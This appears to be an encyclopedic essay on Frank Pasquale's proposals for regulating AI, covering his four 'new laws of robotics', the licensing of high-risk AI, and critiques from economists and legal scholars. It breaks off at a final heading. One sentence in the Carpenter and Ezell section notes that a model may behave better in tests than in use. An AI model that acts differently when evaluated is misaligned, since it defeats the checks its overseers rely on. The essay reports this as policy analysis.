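# Criticisms of Frank Pasquale's proposals for regulating AI, and his replies

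## What Pasquale proposes

Frank Pasquale is an American law professor at Cornell Law School and Cornell Tech who studies how the law should treat artificial intelligence. He is best known for *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about the secret algorithms that credit bureaus, search engines and banks use to sort people and information.

Pasquale's book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) sets out four principles for governing AI. The first is that AI should assist professionals instead of replacing them. Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri, a data protection scholar at Leiden University, have also argued that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its maker has justified it to a public authority. High-risk AI means, roughly, AI used where errors threaten people's safety or basic rights, as in medicine, hiring, credit and policing.

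### The four laws

The book's title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who in 1942 gave his fictional robots three laws: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an extract from the book, directs his own laws at the people who build robots. In brief:

1. AI and robots should complement professionals, not replace them.
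2. They should not counterfeit humanity.
3. They should not intensify zero-sum arms races.
4. They must always indicate who created them, who controls them and who owns them.

Pasquale illustrates the first law in Brooklyn Law School's *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), an interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger. In his example, a robot tells a family waiting outside an intensive care unit that the patient has a 95% chance of dying within ten days, then offers to discuss ending treatment. Pasquale says the prediction could be very useful to the medical staff, but he objects to a machine delivering it, even if that would be cheaper for the hospital. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, reviewing the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Humanizing Automation*, applies the same law to radiology, where software that finds tumours becomes another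 tool for doctors, alongside x-rays and blood tests.

The second law concerns machines that imitate feelings. Pasquale holds that emotions depend on having a body, so a robot that displays them deceives people. In *A World Ruled by Persons, Not Machines*, Chappe writes that fake empathy can lower the value people place on real empathy, just as forged banknotes weaken trust in a currency.

The third law covers autonomous weapons and automated cyberattacks, which also worry writers on AI safety. It also covers some less obvious contests that Chappe identifies in the book, such as technology firms racing to gather data, and individuals giving up more and more personal information to keep their ratings ahead of other people's.

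Under the fourth law, every system must have an identifiable person or firm responsible for it. The original creator must build in constraints that record what influences the system as it changes and that prevent bad outcomes. Anyone who hacks or disables those constraints takes over the responsibility. Chappe reports that Pasquale favours strict liability where a machine substitutes for human labour, so the developer would pay for harm even if nobody was negligent. Pasquale fears that a more lenient rule would reward firms for automating before the technology is ready.

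### Who counts as a professional

The reach of the first law depends on how "profession" is defined, and Pasquale defines it broadly. *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, Squitieri's law journal review of the book, quotes him as calling his definition "capacious" and extending it to many unionized workers. Members of a profession have some say in how their work is organised, and in exchange they owe duties to the public. Doctors and lawyers fit this description, and teachers, nurses, journalists and home health aides can too.

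In *New Laws of Robotics with Frank Pasquale* (2020), a Money on the Left podcast interview, Pasquale says he wants front-line resistance to have legal and institutional backing, and gives a teachers' union as an example. If a school wanted to install a camera system that photographs every pupil's face each second and scores it for attention, the teachers would have a selfish reason to refuse, since the cameras could film them too. Ideally, they would also speak for the pupils, who have no comparable bargaining power.

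Pasquale's case for human judgment is partly about knowledge. *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a 2019 essay, objects to how automation enthusiasts break a profession into jobs, jobs into tasks, and tasks into observation, information processing and action. Pasquale grants that software can manage the temperature of a server farm better than any human expert, because it can respond to airflow, weather and computing load from second to second. He thinks medicine and teaching are different because people disagree about the goal. For example, they may disagree about whether a patient with a slight ache should learn to live with it, take a drug or do physical therapy. An algorithm needs a target to optimise, so whoever picks the target settles the dispute in advance.

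Squitieri cites an example of a flawed target from Pasquale's earlier work. Poorer patients do worse after organ transplants, possibly because of difficulties caused by low income. A system trained on those results may recommend against treating poor patients, even though they are physically no worse as candidates.

The other part of Pasquale's case concerns accountability. He admits that professionals make mistakes and have biases. But he argues that a local doctor or teacher is an identifiable person who knows the circumstances and has to face the people she serves, while the designers of a central system work far away behind complicated corporate structures. Dispersed professionals also vary, so they can check one another, which he contrasts with the "mental monoculture" of a single algorithm applied everywhere. In one of his examples, a teacher can move the multiplication lesson when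 an unseasonably warm afternoon has made the class restless. In *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, a 2020 interview credited to Pasquale and Vaheesan, he adds that if an AI grades a test badly, the teacher is there to review it.

Pasquale does not want to keep every job. Robotic meatcutters "make sense" to him, but robotic day care gives him pause. He would have machines take over dangerous or degrading work as long as the people now doing it are fairly paid and can move into other roles. He told Selinger he was content for robots to clean hotels and hospitals and to do far more of the mining. *What Is the Future of Automation Post-COVID-19?* (2020), Academia Sinica's abstract for a public event on the book, makes the same allowance for replacing warehouse, meat-packing and farm workers who feared infection, given some plausible promise of income and future jobs.

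Pasquale does not draw the line by occupation alone. In the interview with Vaheesan, he also imagines workers in logistics, cleaning, agriculture and mining unionizing and professionalizing to gain more say in which technology their industries adopt. He says that wanting to keep a salary is not enough reason to stop a machine, and that horse-and-buggy drivers should not have been able to block the car.

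### The licensing scheme

Alongside the four laws, which are principles, Pasquale proposes a licensing procedure, an idea he came to through data protection. In *Licensure as Data Governance*, an essay the Knight Institute published in September 2021, he objects that regulators presume a firm's data practices are legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. For the largest firms, he writes, the eventual fine is about as painful as a parking ticket. He proposes reversing this presumption by requiring a firm to certify that its practices meet certain standards before it collects, analyses or uses data.

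Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, apply this reversal to AI systems. They want to add *ex ante* regulation (control before a product is used) to *ex post* regulation (penalties or compensation after it has done harm). They take their definition of high-risk AI from the draft of the EU's AI Act. The definition covers AI inside products such as cars, toys and medical devices, and AI used in listed fields that include education, employment, essential services, policing and border control.

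Under the scheme, a high-risk system is presumed unlawful unless its provider proves that it does not discriminate, manipulate or err, and that it serves a lawful purpose. *From Transparency to Justification*, an earlier working paper (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022), describes the procedure. A developer first assesses the risks of its own system and certifies the result. If the assessment puts the system in the high-risk class, the developer must then apply for approval to a strict regulator, such as a data protection agency.

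The regulator examines a justification, which Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish from an explanation. An explanation describes how the system reached a decision, while a justification requires a norm and proof that the decision meets it. A lender could fully explain how its software turned down an applicant and still have no justification for the refusal.

The application has to show that the system meets five requirements: security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Malgieri and Pasquale draw most of the detail from the data protection principles in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

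- **Security** covers digital and physical safety, including weaknesses that attackers could exploit.
- **Non-discrimination** already has a model in credit law. American lenders may not use race, sex, marital status, religion or receipt of public assistance in their scoring systems, and an authority could license only those systems that demonstrably leave such factors out.
- **Accuracy** applies to the input data and also to the algorithm, which must produce accurate results for the purpose at hand.
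- **Appropriateness** comes closest to the GDPR's rules on purpose and on collecting no more data than necessary. An employer looking for the best candidate has no need to know an applicant's religion or likelihood of taking maternity leave.
- **Correctability** has its nearest match in the right to contest an automated decision, which is worth little unless the provider has concrete steps for handling a challenge.

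Malgieri and Pasquale want AI systems checked before release, even though courts and regulators can already impose penalties afterwards. One of their reasons comes from Italy, where in 2023 the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika after large numbers of people had begun using them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but many users were distressed when they lost the services. By then, the regulator could do harm either by allowing the products or by banning them.

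They concede that their standard "may not seem administrable now" because so many companies already use AI. So they would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies and extend the rules gradually. For example, a provider might have to demonstrate basic fairness, accuracy and validity once its system affects more than one million people. (In the 2021 essay, the one million were people whose sensitive data a firm had accumulated.) Smaller providers might face lighter terms, and systems already in use might count as licensed.

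Fees from applicants would help pay for the regulator, as they do for the US Food and Drug Administration, the precedent for this proposal, which gets part of its budget from drug companies seeking approval for their products. Supervision would continue after a firm got its licence. Malgieri and Pasquale expect audits, licence renewals like those for ageing drivers, and ordinary penalties for firms that break their promises once licensed.

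### Beyond the GDPR and the draft AI Act

The scheme builds on two European laws. Malgieri and Pasquale wrote about the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. The EU adopted an amended version in 2024, so not all of their criticisms apply to the current Act.

| | GDPR | Draft AI Act | Malgieri and Pasquale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before launch | No general need for official permission, even for high-risk processing | Conformity assessment before sale | Public authorisation, on the strength of a justification |
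| Systems covered | Those that process personal data | Listed high-risk systems | High-risk systems, and in some passages all AI |
| Main standards | Fairness, lawfulness, transparency and other data principles | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity | Principles like the GDPR's, even where the GDPR does not apply |
| Who sees the results | People affected by automated decisions can get information about them | Documentation stays confidential | The public sees the justification or a summary |

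They call the draft Act a "timid" version of their own idea. It treated chatbots, emotion detection and deepfakes as limited risks that needed no prior assessment, although, they note, a chatbot had already encouraged at least one person's suicide. It did not make fairness a condition of approval. The paperwork was also secret, so people wronged by a system could not use the documents to contest a decision or sue.

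The 2023 article is unclear about which AI systems its scheme would cover. Its abstract and conclusion confine the presumption of unlawfulness to high-risk AI, but its comparison with the draft Act describes a scheme requiring justification for every AI system before it goes on sale.

### A worked example

The 2021 essay and the 2023 article use the same case to show what a licence would permit. Researchers studied people who had searched extensively for information about Parkinson's disease on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They found that, six months before those searches, these people had moved the mouse with small tremors that set them apart from other users. Machine learning detected this difference, which no human observer could have seen, from variations in speed and motion measured in microseconds.

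A health care provider could get a licence to draw this inference about a person in order to offer early diagnosis and support. Scientists could study the pattern and publish the general finding. A company would get no licence if it meant to use the result to discriminate, say by turning away people likely to fall ill, or if it could show no health reason for wanting it. For such a company, even making the inference would be illegal. This is much stricter than a ban on acting on the inference, which an outsider would struggle to enforce against a firm that keeps its methods secret. Approval would also depend on who is using a technique and for what. Malgieri and Pasquale treat facial recognition the same way. They would consider licensing a specialised database of terrorists' faces but refuse a licence to use the technology for ticketing speeding drivers.

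### Two kinds of licence

The disputes over Pasquale's work involve two kinds of licensing. AI licensing, which he and Malgieri propose, requires a public body to approve an AI system before it can be sold or used. Occupational licensing requires a person to hold a state permit to practise an occupation, as with doctors and, in many places, hairdressers.

Pasquale told Selinger that software engineers should have "a license to lose", which the authorities could suspend or revoke if an engineer took part in an egregious scam. Engineers could then refuse an unethical project because it would end their careers, and their employer could not just find someone more willing. On *Money on the Left*, he conceded that some occupational licensing is "certainly unnecessary" but defended the rest partly as a way for workers to protect their wages after unions declined.

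A state could adopt either kind of licence without the other. It could license every doctor and still let anyone sell diagnostic software. It could also approve a diagnostic system under the Malgieri–Pasquale scheme, and hospitals could then use it in place of doctors, since none of the five requirements refers to the people who previously did the work.

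## Does licensing AI protect large firms and slow innovation?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and other witnesses urged a US Senate committee to regulate AI and welcomed, at least in part, the idea of licensing powerful systems. Malgieri and Pasquale cite the backing of "some leading AI developers and vendors" in favour of their own scheme. Opponents find that backing suspicious, because a dominant firm can afford an approval process that might put its rivals out of business.

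### The case against an AI regulator

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made the case against licensing soon after the hearing, in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), a paper for R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets. They were answering senators and do not name Pasquale. But Pasquale and Malgieri want something similar, and list a 2017 law review article called "An FDA for Algorithms" among their forerunners.

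Thierer had earlier written *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book named for the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with problems as they appear. Malgieri and Pasquale would reverse that default for high-risk AI.

Agencies are usually created to provide expertise. Thierer and Chilson grant that AI has a common technical core, but argue that deciding whether to allow a particular use requires knowledge of its field, such as transport, policing or music, which dozens of existing agencies already have. In their view, an agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy, acting as a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress. The United States has never had a general regulator for software or computers. It has bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can take unsafe products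 off the market, and the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues deceptive businesses. Where existing agencies fail to address serious risks, Thierer and Chilson would first strengthen the agency that knows the industry.

They also fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. They think the danger is greatest when an agency writes rules for a single industry, because the agency and the established firms both want to avoid disruption. Firms that help draft the first rules can choose rules that cost their competitors more. Thierer and Chilson expect open-source developers to be among the losers.

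Their complaint about speed concerns compulsory audits and the EU's pre-sale assessments, though it applies at least as strongly to licences. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many assessments would be out of date before anyone finished them. Each required approval would also give opponents of AI a chance to stall a product.

The objection about expertise applies only partly to Pasquale, because he and Malgieri would accept an existing body, such as a data protection agency, as the licensing authority. But that agency would still have to judge medical, hiring and policing software, and Thierer and Chilson object to that breadth. The two sides are closer on medicine, where the FDA already approves products before sale and Thierer and Chilson do not propose to stop it. They disagree most about fields such as hiring, where American employers can buy screening software without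 anyone's approval.

### Evidence on cost and capture

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks laws written for a particular technology are usually a mistake, and gives some real cases involving small firms in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it lacked the means to comply. California's attorney general predicted that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the cost of the state's 2018 privacy law.

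Neither law licenses AI, and the California finding was a forecast, but the same mechanism would apply to AI licensing. Testing a hiring system for bias costs roughly the same whether ten employers use it or ten thousand, so a smaller firm pays much more per customer.

The California law is also an example of capture. Legislators passed it quickly to avoid a stricter ballot initiative, and Dickinson says they relied partly on wording from lobbyists, who softened the law. He concedes that it still expanded people's rights. Capture that weakens rules should worry Pasquale most, because a captured licensing body could give discriminatory systems official approval.

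In the section of their article on objections, Malgieri and Pasquale discuss whether existing institutions could handle licensing and whether it would violate free speech, but not whether firms might capture the regulator. Publishing each justification, or a summary of it, would let outsiders see what the regulator had accepted, which could discourage capture. But applicants' fees would help fund the regulator, giving it a financial reason to satisfy firms that apply often.

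### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson would rely mainly on existing law, such as negligence, product liability and fraud, and let judges adapt it case by case. His hardest example is a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The fault might lie in the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems, and the victim may be unable to prove which.

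He thinks courts could deal with this by leaving the loss to insurance, imposing strict liability on the maker, or using an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under that doctrine, a court presumes the defendant was careless if that kind of accident normally happens only through carelessness, and the defendant must prove otherwise. In the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, a court let the case go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software bug.

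Pasquale accepts some of this, since he himself favours strict liability where a machine replaces human labour. But he and Malgieri doubt that lawsuits are enough. They argue that litigation takes years, that the abuses people discover are "only the tip of an iceberg", and that money cannot make up for some wrongs.

Dickinson's proposal works best for car crashes, because the victim knows that something has gone wrong. A job applicant screened out by a program may never learn that a program was involved, and so never sue. The argument for reviewing systems before they are used is much stronger for harms like this. But a regulator with the power to inspect systems already in use could find some of the same discrimination without reviewing every system in advance.

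### Where drug approval fits badly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024), two Harvard researchers who are not opposed to regulation, examine what conditions an industry must meet for FDA-style regulation to work. They focus on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, and list Malgieri and Pasquale's article among the proposals for licensing on the FDA model.

They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes the firm run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the product can go on sale. This works for drugs because the product is a particular molecule, scientists know which side effects to look for, trials produce large samples, and it is hard to develop and sell a medicine in secret.

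Frontier AI lacks most of these features. A customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval. This changes its risks, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The firm that deploys a model is often not the one that built it, and may lack the access needed to test it properly. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

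Supervision after approval is difficult even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. This record also bears on Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, which relies on audits and renewals to keep licence holders compliant.

How much of the critique applies to their scheme depends on what they would license. A program that ranks job applicants has a definite purpose, and an examiner can use thousands of applications to measure whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. That test is much closer to a drug trial than testing a general model for dangers nobody has yet seen is. Modifications remain a problem, and their own standards make it worse, because they want providers to correct errors, and if every correction needed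 a new application, approval would delay it. Their licences also depend on who is using a system and for what, so one model could need many approvals.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may only be feasible in "something like an oligopoly", where the regulator has a manageable number of firms to watch. Thierer and Chilson argue that licensing would do harm by concentrating the market. If Carpenter and Ezell are right, licensing may also need that concentration to work.

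They describe another advantage for established firms. A drug company with more products on the way wants a good reputation with the regulator, because it can improve the chance of approval and shorten the wait. This encourages good behaviour, but a new company has no reputation to draw on.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude from this that licensing is impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. They suggest that AI regulation could develop similarly, with reporting rules and better tests coming before any veto.

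### Pasquale's replies, tested

Malgieri and Pasquale answer the worry about small firms with thresholds based on size. Many existing laws use similar thresholds. Some duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms that reach at least 45 million people in the Union, a tenth of its population, and many American laws on data breaches apply only once a breach exposes 500 or 1,000 records.

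But they concede that a small firm can be dangerous, citing a start-up whose software scores students and one that sorts people by sensitive biometric data. So they prefer a "nuanced" regime to outright exemptions, and say that the risks may justify applying the law widely from the start. Applying it widely brings back the problem of fixed costs, because the student-scoring start-up would need much the same evidence as a large company to prove that its system is accurate and fair. Exempting it from that requirement would leave the students unprotected. A public testing service, or fees that rise with revenue, could shift some of the cost of testing but would not remove it.

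They also acknowledge that a licensing law might treat older systems as already licensed. This would make the law easier to introduce and avoid suddenly shutting down services that people use. It would also favor firms already in the market, whose products could stay on sale untested while every newcomer had to apply. An exemption that expired after two or three years would do less damage to competition.

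Their second reply cites credit scoring as a precedent. American law forbids lenders to use traits such as race and limits how long old debts and lawsuits can stay on a credit report. Germany, France and the United Kingdom bar the use of ethnic origin and political opinion. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let car insurers use credit scores at all. Malgieri and Pasquale are right that lending has survived these rules, which is good evidence against the claim that any restriction on data will wreck an industry. It is weaker evidence for licensing, because the American laws penalize lenders for prohibited practices but do not require a regulator's approval for each new scoring model. Malgieri and Pasquale would add that requirement, and credit law offers little evidence of how long approval would take or whom it would keep out.

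Italy caused distress when it blocked Replika, which shows that waiting until after a product launches to regulate it can do harm. Thierer and Chilson do not address this harm. However, the definition of high-risk AI that Malgieri and Pasquale borrow from the EU leaves out chatbots, so a licensing law limited to high-risk AI would have let Replika launch without review. A law covering all AI would have applied to Replika, but it would also have created the economy-wide regulator that Thierer and Chilson warn about.

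The threshold of one million users causes a similar difficulty, because many of them may already depend on the product by the time review starts. The regulator then faces the same choice that the Italian authority did. A lower threshold for products designed to form attachments would help, as would a short check before launch, followed by a fuller one as the product grows.

### Which government should decide?

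Unlike the critics above, Chad Squitieri addresses Pasquale directly. In his review of *New Laws of Robotics*, Squitieri accepts much of the case against handing professional decisions to a few distant programmers, and applies it to government as well. Pasquale objects to the "mental monoculture" of a single algorithm. But he seems to have federal regulators in mind when he discusses enforcement, and in an interview he proposed independent agencies like those of the New Deal. Squitieri thinks one set of federal rules for every profession could also produce a monoculture.

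Pasquale would give the states the leading role. They already license doctors and lawyers, they can try different rules and copy what works, and their officials know local conditions. He writes that an official in Washington might decide that coal mining is degrading work fit only for machines, while one in West Virginia would know miners who take pride in doing what their parents did. His model is legal ethics, where the American Bar Association drafts national rules and each state adapts them.

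Squitieri thanks Pasquale for commenting on drafts of the review. Pasquale's later article with Malgieri touches on the question only for Europe. Malgieri and Pasquale write that dividing duties between the European Commission and member states can become "dizzyingly complicated", and that existing institutions may have to adapt to the role. They do not say whether the federal government or the states should issue licences in the United States.

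The objection is fair, but Pasquale could answer it. His book leaves some standards to local bodies, and a national minimum safety standard need not dictate how a doctor uses an approved tool. State control also has a drawback that Squitieri does not weigh against its benefits. A start-up that needed approval from fifty states would be worse off than one that needed it from a single agency. Anyone who fears both central power and barriers to entry has to trade one off against the other, perhaps by letting states recognise each other's approvals.

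### Free speech

US courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. An AI licence might be a prior restraint if software or its output is speech. Malgieri and Pasquale reply that cities require permits for parades, and that a court applied only an intermediate level of scrutiny to Illinois's biometric data law in a case involving Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

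Mark and Scher reach a broadly similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They work for organisations concerned with AI safety and favour restricting dangerous models. They expect courts to protect the text people produce with language models, but probably not the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. They think a licensing law could survive a legal challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a court, and if the government had to justify each refusal.

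The last of these conditions is a problem for Pasquale, whose scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer. Courts waive the safeguards for rules that ignore content and regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, so the parade comparison is very important to his case. The comparison seems easier to defend for a face-scanning system than for a chatbot, because an examiner checking a chatbot for manipulation would have to read what it writes. Mark and Scher also worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Thierer and Chilson said the same in opposing regulation, so opponents of regulation are not the only ones concerned about delay.

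### The law in December 2026

No American law yet requires the kind of approval Pasquale wants for high-risk AI in general. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These bills concern frontier models, which Carpenter and Ezell found a poor fit for drug-style approval, and would not require a licence for the software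 an employer uses in hiring.

The EU has adopted pre-sale checks for high-risk AI systems, but an amendment has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives firms time to prepare, but it also postpones researchers' best chance to see how such checks affect a market.

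Once the duties apply, researchers could compare how the number of new firms selling, say, hiring software changes in Europe and in countries that have no such rule. If fewer small firms entered the market, or large companies bought more start-ups, that would support Thierer and Chilson. European checks are lighter than a public licence, so a small effect there would not fully answer the criticism of Pasquale's scheme. The studies that Dickinson cites on the GDPR and innovation cannot settle the matter either, because the GDPR generally lets firms process data without asking a regulator first.

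The test of licensing itself is how long applicants wait. Regulators would need to publish waiting times separately for newcomers and established firms, and for new systems and updates. If newcomers waited no longer than established firms with similar products, the charge of regulatory capture would be much weaker. The critics would still be right about delay if routine updates took months to approve, even if the regulator were honest. Waiting times would also have to be weighed against the number of serious faults examiners found before release, since a slow process that caught many might still be worthwhile.

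## Should the law protect professionals from automation?

If a regulator approved a diagnostic AI system, a hospital might want to use it in place of some doctors. Pasquale's first law, that AI should assist professionals and not replace them, would block this even if the system worked well. Many economists already think the law protects too many occupations from competition, and this rule would extend that protection to competition from machines.

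### The cost of keeping people out

Occupational licensing makes people spend time and money on training before they can work in an occupation, so fewer people enter it, and those who do can charge more. Customers pay the higher price or go without, and people too poor or too busy to train have to find other work. Workers already in the occupation often support a new licensing law, which may exempt them from the training it requires of everyone else.

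Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated these effects by comparing states with different licensing rules, such as Minnesota, which licenses dental assistants, and Wisconsin, which does not. They used a government survey that has asked about licences since 2015 to measure how wages, hours and employment differed where an unusually large share of an occupation's workers held a licence, after allowing for what was typical of that occupation and that state.

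Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%. Customers valued licensed workers more, but only enough to offset 80% of the higher price. The higher wages covered about 60% of workers' costs for the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers together got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of the loss. These results count against defending licensing as a way to help workers.

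These figures describe occupations that only some states license, so they are weak evidence about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate to such occupations, they find that a licence raises what customers will pay by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They also assume that bad work harms only the customer, which is untrue of construction, for example.

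An economist could use the study, which is not about AI or Pasquale, to argue that an assist-only rule is worse than a licence. A person can meet a licensing requirement by training, but a machine could never satisfy an assist-only rule by performing well, and every service would have to include some of a professional's paid time. The favourable result for doctors would not justify the rule either. In Kleiner and Soltas's model, licensing helps because customers cannot tell who is well trained, and a regulator could also test a machine on the customer's behalf.

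Some American rules already exclude machines, mostly by accident. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that favours light regulation of AI, listed several in its 2025 comments to the White House science office. Pilots need a medical certificate, which makes no sense for software. Car brakes must work by a foot control. General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car in January 2018, and the safety regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment. The company withdrew the request in 2020, before the regulator had made a decision. ICLE would replace such rules with performance tests, such as whether a vehicle can stay in its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals.

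Pasquale would probably accept cars without a brake pedal. In the extract from his book, he calls it an open question which barriers to robots make sense and which should be removed, and elsewhere he welcomes safer transport as a benefit of AI. He would disagree with ICLE about whether performance tests can serve the same purpose in a classroom or a hospice.

### People who have no professional

Richard Susskind, who has worked on AI and law since the 1980s, and his son Daniel, an economist, make a different case for replacing professionals. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), a paper based on their 2015 book of the same name, describes a "grand bargain" in which society gives professions exclusive rights over certain work and trusts them to look after the knowledge it requires. They think the bargain is failing because most people cannot afford a first-rate professional,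 or any at all.

One of the Susskinds' examples is a program that Richard Susskind helped build in the 1980s with the leading expert on a new British law about hidden damage. It told users whether the law applied to them and when it was too late to sue, so they no longer had to consult the expert. By the time of the paper, almost 48 million Americans were using online systems to prepare their tax returns. The Susskinds expect technology to help some professionals and replace others for a while, but mainly to replace them in the long run.

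This objection is harder for Pasquale to answer than the one about prices, because even a mediocre program may be an improvement for someone who has no lawyer, though a good lawyer would do better.

In *Automating the Professions?*, his review of the book, Pasquale imagines a person using an app to sue a large corporation. If the claim is frivolous, the court may penalise her, and if it is serious, the company's human lawyers will probably outmanoeuvre her. Companies may also automate their defence with better software than she can get. He blames unequal access to justice on unequal resources, and suggests taxing the wealthy to pay for poor people's access to human experts.

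The reply is strong for lawsuits, where an opponent can spend money to defeat the app, but much weaker for a tax return or a question about a filing deadline. The review itself says that software mostly takes on work that lawyers rarely did or made little money from, such as simple wills. Public funding would meet the Susskinds' complaint if a legislature provided it, but until then a strict assist-only rule would leave the poorest clients with neither the lawyer nor the program. The review does not call for a ban on such tools, and an exemption for simple services would do little to weaken Pasquale's position.

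### Work without an agreed goal

Professionals often say that a machine cannot exercise judgment. The Susskinds call this the "AI Fallacy", the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. Garry Kasparov could not have explained how he chose his chess moves, but the IBM computer Deep Blue still beat him in 1997 by examining up to 330 million moves a second.

Pasquale's best answer is that the goals of professional work are often disputed, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. In his review of the Susskinds, he adds that professionals often have to work out what their task is. A teacher with a disruptive pupil, for example, can attend to him or send him out so that the others can learn. Pasquale also asks how far an American health insurer may make a patient travel to see a gastroenterologist. He would "love to see" the algorithm that settles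 whether 25 miles is too far, since the answer depends on who owns a car and where the buses run.

ICLE's approach suits cars better than schools. Regulators can write a test for staying in lane because nobody disputes that cars should do it. To write a test for good teaching, they would have to take sides on disputed questions, such as whether exam results matter more than kindness.

But disagreement about goals does not show that a professional must resolve it. A system could follow each patient's stated wishes instead of pursuing one fixed goal for everyone, and doctors can also impose their own preferences. The argument for professionals is most convincing when the people affected want incompatible things, as in a classroom, or when a patient can no longer say what she wants. Somebody then has to decide, and Pasquale wants that to be a person who is directly responsible.

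### Who would get the savings?

The economists assume that cheaper labour means cheaper services. Vaheesan and Pasquale doubt this in *The Politics of Professionalism*, which argues against using competition law on licensed occupations. Sandeep Vaheesan is the legal director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. If a state required less training for nurses, hospitals might pay new nurses less because they had smaller student debts, but patients' bills need not fall. Managers and shareholders could keep the difference. They could also keep the money a hospital saved by replacing nurses with machines.

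Vaheesan and Pasquale say that licensing creates "market shelters", which stop employers from using a large pool of unemployed people to hold wages down. They compare licensing to a minimum wage or a union. Higher pay may also attract more diligent people over time, which would benefit later customers. Some bad work also harms people who never agreed to it. For example, if a landlord hires a cheap, unlicensed plumber and the pipes leak, the neighbours end up with mould in their homes.

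Some of their evidence is weak. They mention 43 deaths over ten years in unlicensed day care centres in Virginia, but without the death rate in licensed centres, readers cannot tell how many lives licensing would have saved.

In a blog post, *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, Pasquale and Vaheesan ask whether a town is better off with 100 hairdressers earning $10,000 a year than with 50 earning $20,000. Total pay is the same in both cases, but Kleiner and Soltas's estimates imply that licensing reduces it. With 29% fewer workers, each would have to earn about 41% more to keep total pay level, but the estimated rise in wages and hours adds only about 18%. Hairdressing may differ from the average, since barbers, at least, need a licence almost everywhere in the United States, but the example is still much more favourable to workers than the evidence suggests.

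The post concedes that higher wages may come at the expense of current customers. In *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 2)*, Pasquale and Vaheesan also accept that some licensing requirements hurt marginalised groups. Their article came out before Kleiner and Soltas's estimate, to which Pasquale has no known reply. He could fairly say that a study of what workers earn and customers will pay leaves out control over the workplace, which he values separately.

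Pasquale told Lawrence Joseph in Commonweal that professions at their best give workers power over their field, so that investors and politicians do not run it alone. He argues that building a robot doctor would take so much data and money that a few technology companies would have an outsized say in the future of medicine. Many more developers could build tools that help doctors, and they would have to work with doctors. On the podcast Money on the Left, he gives an example of what happens when professionals lack a say. American physicians had to enter far more data into electronic health records, were not really paid for the extra work, and often burned out.

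But workers can have a voice without a ban on replacing them. A union can bargain over how an employer introduces a machine and who shares the savings, even if it has no right to refuse the machine permanently. Professionals also have interests of their own, as Pasquale admits when he says that a teacher's wish to keep earning a salary is no argument for stopping educational AI.

### Wages as other people's income

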